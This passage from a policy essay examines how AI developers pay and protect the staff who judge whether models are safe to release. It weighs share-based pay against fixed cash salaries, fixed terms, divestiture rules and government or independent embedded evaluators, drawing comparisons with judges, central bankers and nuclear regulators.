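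A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee but has far more money at stake. Suppose a co-founder owns 1 percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of public trading in November 2026. A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost that person $875 million. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If this founder had already done so, he or she would lose $175 million and the charities would lose the rest.

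Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. That is short for someone who may have to recommend against a product the leadership wants, although members who aren't reappointed can presumably keep their ordinary jobs.

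The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. At that time, the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could stop a release. They also agreed that Kolter would sit on the board of the non-profit that controls the company, but not on the company's own board. This arrangement is the closest to a bank's risk committee with an outside chair. But the committee supervises a decision that starts with the chief executive, and it relies largely on employees for information.

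Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The company has described two senior councils that do this kind of work. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. Both therefore had other important jobs at the lab, whereas a bank under the OCC's standards needs a separate head of risk with direct access to the board.

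### What is public about their pay and shares

None of the three frameworks, in their 2025 versions, describes how the company pays the people who judge or approve a release, or states whether those people own shares.

Job advertisements give some evidence of how AI developers pay safety staff. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on measuring dangerous capabilities and designing safeguards. It offered a salary of $555,000 plus an unstated amount of equity. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic's advertisements for safety researchers have listed a salary range and offered equity, and Google's have usually offered a salary, a bonus and equity. The advertisements suggest that safety staff get the same kinds of pay as the colleagues whose work they check.

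Suppose a head of preparedness earns $555,000 a year and holds $3 million of company shares. If recommending a delay makes the share price fall 5 percent, the officer loses $150,000, or about 27 percent of a year's salary. The loss might be temporary, and a dangerous release could cost the officer much more if it damaged the company. But the loss from a delay is immediate and likely, while an accident is uncertain and may mostly harm people who own no shares.

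The American banking guidance wouldn't do much about this. A large bank has many businesses, so its share price depends little on any one trading desk, and a reviewer can own shares without having much financial stake in a particular trade. But much of the value of OpenAI or Anthropic depends on a few models. An officer there could have no bonus tied to a product team and still have most of their wealth depend on the models they review. The problem is milder at Google DeepMind, since its parent company, Alphabet, also earns money from search advertising, cloud computing and other businesses.

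Equity can also affect whether safety staff speak out after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and told former employees it would not take back their shares.

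Securities law generally requires listed companies to publish the pay of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers, along with the shares held by directors and top executives. Alphabet has done this for years, but its list of highest-paid executives has not included Legg or Ibrahim. Anthropic had to include the same kinds of information in the public offering documents it filed in October 2026. These rules don't require a company to publish its risk officer's pay unless that person is also a director or one of the top executives.

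### The trustees who may not hold Anthropic's stock

One group at Anthropic, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, are meant to have no financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic called the five trustees "financially disinterested" when it described the trust in 2023. The trust now elects a majority of the company's board. *Fortune* reported in its account of the October filing that trustees may not directly hold company stock.

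The rule lets the trustees choose directors who might slow the company down, without losing money on shares of their own. They also have some protection from dismissal. Under the 2023 arrangement, they serve one-year terms but elect their successors, so an unhappy chief executive can't refuse to renew a trustee's term.

The trustees elect directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. The stock rule covers only the trustees, who don't approve models. A comparable rule at the NRC would ban the people who appoint the commissioners from owning nuclear shares, but let the commissioners and reactor reviewers own as many as they liked. The trust's power is mostly limited to electing directors. *Fortune* reported that a single share, held through a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries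 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

A ban on only direct holdings is narrower than the bans for federal regulators, which also cover spouses and minor children. It also doesn't cover the interests of a trustee's employer. Suppose a trustee runs a charity that receives large gifts of Anthropic stock from the company's founders. The trustee would own no shares, but the charity's budget would depend on the share price. The mayor in *Ward* had a similar interest in his village's income. If the trustee were a federal official, § 208 would count the charity's interest as the trustee's own.

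The word "directly" has mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. Before then, outsiders had few ways to buy the shares, so the rule mainly kept the company from paying its trustees in stock. Now anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and broad index funds will probably own them too. A trustee's interest through such a fund would be tiny, like that of NRC staff who own broad funds, and banning such funds would make it hard for trustees to save for retirement.

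The listing has a larger effect on employees. At the offering price of $83, an employee's 10,000 shares would have been worth $830,000. Their value rose to about $970,000 by the end of the first day, fell below $830,000 within a week and reached roughly $1.2 million by December 4. Staff can now see every day what investors think of the company, and if a model is delayed, they will probably see the reaction within minutes.

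They may also know about the delay first. Insider trading law already applied when Anthropic was private, but a public market makes it much easier to sell quickly and anonymously. Directors and executive officers of listed companies generally have to report their trades within two business days, while senior federal officials have up to 45 days. If they use a pre-arranged trading plan as a defence against insider trading charges, they must normally wait at least 90 days before the first trade, twice the notice that Federal Reserve officials must give. Employees below that level don't have to publish their trades, even if they run the tests that determine whether a model is ready.

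A safety researcher who would prefer to own no stock may not be able to sell it yet. Companies usually bar employees from selling for several months after a public offering, and some of the researcher's shares may not have vested.

### What the law asks of AI developers

The EU is the main jurisdiction to have addressed these incentives. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code's safety chapter asks companies to promote a healthy "risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that staff who assess and reduce large-scale risks have suitable incentives and enough independence to judge those risks without bias.

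The passage has the same purpose as the banking rules but is much less detailed. It doesn't define a suitable incentive, require mainly fixed pay or mention shares. A company could reasonably argue that stock gives safety staff a long-term interest in avoiding disasters, and a regulator would find little in the code to contradict that argument.

The code asks companies to make at least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. This executive must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development. A chief science officer who also approved releases would therefore be a doubtful choice, though a company could give the role to someone else.

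California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Neither the law nor the three leading frameworks cover how developers pay risk staff, so a developer could probably change a risk officer's bonus to reward fast releases without violating its framework.

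Someone also has to check whether a company's risk managers are as independent as it claims. Under the EU code, companies should assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal auditors, who work inside the company but report directly to the board. The auditors could check a model's behaviour, the security systems around it, or how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety objection.

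Gomez and colleagues think audits of decision-making would be the cheapest of these and would go out of date most slowly, because lines of authority change less often than models do. Such an audit could also compare what risk staff earned in years when they approved releases with what they earned after recommending delays. It would not need access to the model, so it would create few of the security problems of technical audits.

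Auditors paid in company shares would have the same problem as the people they were checking. Hiring an outside firm would avoid this, but outsiders might see less and would pose more of a security risk. A team with an internal head and outside specialists is a possible compromise. Few companies had promised even this by late 2025. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero for internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside reviewers were checking how AI developers govern themselves.

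## Paying an AI developer's risk officer like a judge or a central banker

AI developers generally pay their staff partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe. Adam Scholl objected to this in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. A developer's shares would probably fall if it stopped building and releasing models, so the employees responsible for warning of danger could lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

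Suppose a hypothetical risk officer owns 20,000 shares at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic went public. They are worth $1.66 million. If the officer delays a release and the share price falls by 10 percent, the officer loses:

20,000 × $83 × 10% = $166,000

That is 30 percent of a year's pay for someone on $555,000, the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. An officer with no shares would lose nothing directly. But the company could still dismiss the officer, or later offer a helpful one a job with shares. Cash pay is only one part of an arrangement like a judge's or a central banker's.

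### Whether a warning should cost something

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Scholl that the best objection he knew of was that a warning costs evaluators money if they own as many shares as their colleagues, which gives other people more reason to believe it. He did not necessarily endorse this argument, and concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

To test the objection, suppose a developer builds 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. An officer with no shares warns whenever the evidence looks worrying, while an officer with shares waits until it is overwhelming.

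| | Officer paid in cash | Officer with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 9 | 5 |
| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 9 | 1 |
| Proportion of warnings that are right | 50% | 83% |

The shares make each warning more credible, but only because the officer who holds them stays silent about four dangerous models that the officer paid in cash would report. Which form of pay is better depends on who makes the decision. If executives act only on warnings that are at least 75 percent likely to be right, they will stop five dangerous models on the advice of the officer with shares and none on the advice of the officer paid in cash. If the officer can block a release without persuading anyone, the one paid in cash stops nine dangerous models but causes eight more needless delays than the one with shares.

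Scholl answered that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should then do whatever it had committed to do at that level of risk, so the evaluator's personal sacrifice shouldn't matter. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that way. Cash pay is therefore much more useful for an officer with real authority than for an adviser the chief executive can ignore.

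Whether owning shares makes the officer more credible also depends on the audience. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for an AI company, and some already dismiss warnings about AI as marketing, so they will probably put more trust in an officer who owns no shares. Colleagues may be more impressed by one who stands to lose money alongside them.

Greenblatt also worried about loyalty. Employees may accept a costly decision more readily from someone they see as one of their own, and a separate pay scheme could mark evaluators as outsiders. Cash can only partly make up for this. Studies of banks suggest that a risk officer's standing matters, and one of them treated pay close to the chief executive's as a sign of it. A well-paid officer with a veto can probably manage without sharing in the company's gains, but a junior evaluator who needs colleagues' help to run tests may find it harder.

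### Joe Carlsmith's shares in Anthropic

The argument resumed in 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its AI model, Claude. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. Scholl asked why he was taking shares at all, since he might one day conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

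Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but gave reasons not to refuse the shares lightly. He could donate some of the money, and the rest would give him security, help his family and let him fund his own projects. He was also unsure what general rule would be best. If safety staff had to give up shares with nothing in return, their jobs would pay far less than jobs making models more capable, and some strong researchers would choose the better-paid work. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

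His worry about recruitment is a good reason not to rely on volunteers, but it is a much weaker objection to Scholl's proposal, in which the company makes up the difference in cash.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that the shares had almost no effect on their judgment, and that they couldn't remember thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. Someone else replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Tumey*, where it asked what would tempt the average judge rather than whether Mayor Pugh had felt tempted.

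The same employee's stronger argument was that friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distort judgment far more than shares do. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. No pay rule can fix that. At a minimum, Saunders wants every decision that risks a disaster to involve some people without a conflict of interest.

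### Cash pay fixed for the whole term

Like judges and Federal Reserve governors, the officer would receive a flat cash salary set in advance, with no bonus.

Replacing the shares with cash is expensive but affordable. Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so an officer on a $555,000 salary would need about $2 million a year in total cash pay to make up for not receiving an average employee's shares. For a team of 30 evaluators, the extra cash would cost $45 million a year. One person replying to Scholl's post estimated that paying a thousand technical staff entirely in cash would cost $600 million a year, based on the lower pay of 2024, and another pointed out that only a small fraction of those staff evaluate risks.

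Keeping the salary fixed becomes harder once the share price rises. If colleagues each receive $1.5 million of shares and the price doubles, they each have $3 million and the officer still has $1.5 million. The company may then want to give the officer a raise. But an officer who expects a raise whenever the shares do well has much the same interest in the share price as one paid in shares. Linking the salary to consumer prices would avoid this, much as James Madison hoped to link judges' salaries to the price of wheat. Gouverneur Morris's objection would still apply, because the officer's salary could keep pace with inflation and the officer might still be unable to afford a house near the office, where newly rich colleagues also live.

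The arrangement will therefore put off people who expect the shares to rise sharply. Those who accept are likely to be less interested in money or more pessimistic about the company. Less interest in money is welcome in a risk officer, but pessimism could introduce a different bias.

A fixed salary also depends on the employer's survival, which is the main difference from a judge's. The United States will not go bankrupt because of one verdict, but a small AI developer might fail if it has to hold back its best model for a year. Suppose the officer earns $2 million a year, has four years left and could earn $1 million a year elsewhere. The company's failure would cost the officer $4 million. If blocking a release makes failure 5 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is:

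5% × $4 million = $200,000

That is more than the $166,000 the officer would have lost on the shares. The 5 percent is probably far too high for a company as large as Anthropic, but plausible for a developer that depends on its next round of investment.

The company could solve this by putting the whole term's salary into a trust on the day it appoints the officer. American companies often put executives' deferred pay into a "rabbi trust," which postpones the tax but lets creditors take the money if the company goes bankrupt. But the officer would need a trust that creditors can't reach, even if some of the tax is then due earlier.

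Even if salaries are prepaid, the developer still profits from a release, and it could respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting the team's staff or computing power. In *Ward* and *Caliste*, the problem was likewise money that went to the village or the court, not to the judge. Someone other than the chief executive should therefore set the team's budget for several years at a time.

If the officer is paid only in cash but the staff who design and run the tests still own shares, those staff could present results in a flattering way before the officer sees them. The rule should cover at least anyone who can decide what goes into the safety assessment. Including these staff would make it harder to borrow a researcher from another team for a few months, because the researcher would have to change pay schemes and sell shares.

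### Paying for being right

Some readers of Scholl's post preferred to reward good judgment. One suggested paying evaluators nothing until someone proves them right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude people without other income, and that someone who works for nothing is probably being rewarded elsewhere. Another proposal was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and enormously beneficial.

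In another reply, a reader noted that before the 1930s, American law made bankers share in the losses from bank failures. Shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares. The reader wondered whether the people who control or finance AI development should have similar personal responsibility.

These schemes need an observable outcome. Carl Walsh could propose tying a central banker's pay to inflation because governments publish the inflation rate. If a risk officer blocks a dangerous model, the accident never happens, and it may be impossible to tell that model from a safe one that the officer delayed for no reason. Personal liability would punish the risk officer only for bad approvals, so the officer could avoid it by approving nothing. No individual could pay for a major disaster anyway.

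### A fixed term, and who can end it

Carlsmith noted that even someone paid in cash may avoid making trouble for fear of losing the salary. A fixed term, with removal only for cause, would reduce that fear.

NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, which seems a reasonable length for a risk officer too. Unlike theirs, the officer's term should not be renewable. Elected judges in Pennsylvania and Washington imposed longer sentences as elections approached, and an officer hoping for a second term might likewise become more agreeable towards the end of the first. A poor appointment would also do less damage in five years than under life tenure.

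The contract could allow dismissal for neglect, misconduct or breaking the investment rules, but not for disagreeing about a release. It should require written evidence and time to respond, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Cook*.

This protection would be weaker than Lisa Cook's, because the courts let her stay in office while she sued. American courts rarely make a private company keep an executive it wants to dismiss, and usually award money instead. An officer with three years left at $2 million a year might win $6 million. A company worth more than $1 trillion could easily pay that to get a model released.

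It would help if the company couldn't release a major model while the post is vacant, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't act without three commissioners. Dismissing an officer who was holding up a release would then delay it further. The chief executive could still look for a more obliging replacement, so the body that approves a dismissal should also choose the successor.

That body should own no shares in the company, and few developers have such a body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most obvious candidate, since its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, but Anthropic would have to extend the trust's power over directors to cover executives. Listed companies usually pay their directors partly in shares, so an ordinary board would not qualify. The non-profit that controls OpenAI held about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring, so even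 directors who own no shares would be responsible for an institution whose wealth depends on the share price.

Cash pay has another advantage when an officer leaves. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used its old exit agreements to keep that person from talking to the public or the government. An officer without shares would not have been vulnerable to those agreements.

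### Selling the shares an officer already owns

Like new staff at the NRC and senior officials at the Federal Reserve, a risk officer promoted from inside the company would have to sell any banned shares. But the officer would immediately owe tax on any gain, because private employees cannot get the certificates of divestiture that let federal officials defer it.

Suppose the officer's 20,000 shares were worth $20 each when they vested, and the officer paid income tax on them then. Selling at $83 produces a gain of $63 a share, or $1.26 million in total. Federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent would be about $300,000, and California tax would probably add more than $100,000.

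The officer would have owed tax on selling the shares later anyway, so most of the extra cost comes from paying early. If the officer would otherwise have sold in ten years and can earn 5 percent a year, paying the $300,000 now costs about $116,000 more in today's money. The company could cover that with a one-off payment when the officer takes the job. Shares that haven't vested are simpler, because the company can cancel them and pay cash instead without creating a capital gain.

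Timing the sale of the officer's shares is harder. An employee about to become risk officer may already know that a model has failed a safety test, so selling then could look like insider trading. Forced sales at the Securities and Exchange Commission raised the same suspicion. A developer could require the officer to commit months in advance to a schedule of sales that the officer can't change. At a newly listed company, a ban on employee sales after the offering could delay the sales further. A federal official still holding shares would recuse until they were sold. A risk officer who recused from every release would have nothing to do, so the company should have the shares sold before the appointment begins.

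### Shares pledged to charity

Many employees of AI companies plan to give much of their wealth away, but shares they have pledged to charity still bias them if they care what happens to the charity. The Anthropic employee who replied to Scholl had pledged half of their shares, and said the company added three shares for every one that relatively early employees pledged, up to half of their holdings.

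If the hypothetical officer pledges 10,000 shares on those terms, the charity can expect 40,000 shares. A 10 percent fall in the share price then costs the officer $83,000 and the charity $332,000. An officer who cares as much about the charity as about personal wealth has more at stake after the pledge than before.

The employee thought that one person's pledge made little difference, because colleagues with similar aims would give far more to the same causes. Anyone who supports those causes does already have a reason to want the share price to rise, so selling an officer's own shares can't remove the whole interest. But that is hardly a reason to keep the part that a rule can remove. The officer could give the pledged shares to a charitable fund before starting the job, on condition that the fund sells them promptly. In the United States, the fund would normally owe no capital gains tax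 on the sale.

### AI shares owned by the household

A risk officer could still own shares in other companies that depend on AI. The NRC's ban is a good model because it covers private companies, suppliers and the holdings of spouses and minor children. A similar ban for AI would cover other developers, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI.

A risk officer who owns shares in a competitor has an unusual conflict of interest. If Anthropic delays a model, some of its customers may move to Google, so an officer with Alphabet shares might gain from the delay. But Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic, and a safety scare could reduce the value of every AI company. Banning such holdings is easier than working out which effect is larger.

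A risk officer at an AI developer would find it harder than a nuclear engineer to own a broad fund without a large stake in the industry. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up about a quarter of the S&P 500 index at the end of 2025, so an officer with $1 million in an index fund would have about $250,000 in those five companies. If delaying one model reduced their shares by 1 percent, the officer would lose $2,500, which is small enough to ignore. If the officer's warning persuaded investors that AI in general was too dangerous to release, and the five fell by 20 percent, the officer would lose $50,000. The officer could avoid this exposure by buying government bonds instead.

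The ban would be hardest on couples in which both partners work in AI. The Federal Reserve lets a spouse keep shares received from an employer, but a risk officer whose husband is paid in a competitor's shares has the conflict that the ban is meant to prevent. The officer's company can't change his pay, so it can only refuse to appoint the officer or appoint someone else to decide the matters that affect his employer most.

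A company also has weaker means of enforcement than a government. Section 208 doesn't apply to private employees, so the officer would sign a contract promising to follow the investment rules, with dismissal as the main penalty. The NRC lost track of its forms, and the Federal Reserve learned that officials had broken its rules only from disclosures. A developer should therefore have the officer's brokers send statements directly to the body that can dismiss the officer, not to a colleague in the legal department.

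### The officer's next job

Former federal officials mainly face limits on lobbying their old agencies. Copying those would achieve little in a company, where the most valuable next job may be down the corridor. Suppose the officer could return to research there for three years with $1.5 million of shares a year. If being cooperative made this 20 percentage points more likely, it would be worth:

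20% × $1.5 million × 3 = $900,000

This is more than five times the loss on the original shares. The contract should therefore bar the officer from taking any share-based pay from the company for several years after the term ends, including shares promised during the term.

It is harder to stop the officer from leaving to work for another AI company, because California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. An agreement to stop payments to someone who joins a competitor may also be unenforceable. The company could instead keep the officer on full pay for a final year, with no duties or access to new models. As an employee, the officer couldn't work for a competitor during that year. A longer ban would do more harm than good, since a good specialist might refuse a post that ended their career at 40.

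### Public employees inside the company

Most of these difficulties arise because the developer employs the person who judges its models. Nuclear plants have their own safety staff, but the NRC also stations resident inspectors there, who watch the plant's daily work and report to the agency. Under federal rules, the plant must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors normally spend no more than seven years at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

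A nuclear plant's owner can't dismiss an NRC inspector or offer one a bonus, and inspectors may not own shares in the nuclear companies on the NRC's list. This gives them more independence than any private contract could, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the plant had resident inspectors. The NRC had let the plant postpone a safety inspection for several weeks. The agency's inspector general concluded that the wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, officials with no money at stake had still adopted some of the company's concerns.

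A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill on November 19, with the support of two Democrats and one Republican. Its sponsors released a draft of the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

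*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, describes a similar system. It cites the federal examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and the Defense Department staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners it proposes would deal only with national security and have no say in business decisions.

As federal employees, the evaluators would come under § 208. They could still own up to $15,000 of a listed developer's shares, so an outright ban like the NRC's would be a sensible addition. They could also get certificates of divestiture, which would solve the tax problem for a recruit with valuable shares in a former employer.

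Pay would be a bigger obstacle. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, about a tenth of what an average OpenAI employee might receive in salary and shares. Evaluators might therefore stay only until the companies they test want to hire them, as many FDA drug reviewers seem to have done. Congress could allow higher salaries for a small team. Limits on later jobs would also matter more for government evaluators than for a well-paid company officer.

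Public evaluators would also face pressure from politicians. In November, staff at the federal centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a model to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. An administration that wanted American companies to move faster could ignore its evaluators' findings. A company's risk officer answers to different people, so having both public evaluators and a risk officer would make it harder for one person to silence every warning.

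Private evaluators are another possibility. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent assessors the same kind of access as employees. They would first examine how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The chief executives of leading developers have agreed to host such assessments. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

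If the developer chooses and pays the assessors, they have a reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to a Politico story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The flat fee per case that Mississippi paid its justices of the peace offered the same protection and left the same gap. A strict evaluator could earn the full fee this year and lose the contract next year.

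An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

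This is unusually direct evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of the fixed fee, and a second team can check a smoke reading much more easily than a judgment about an AI model's future behaviour. But developers could copy most of these changes without waiting for Congress, by paying into a common fund that assigns evaluators to companies. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.
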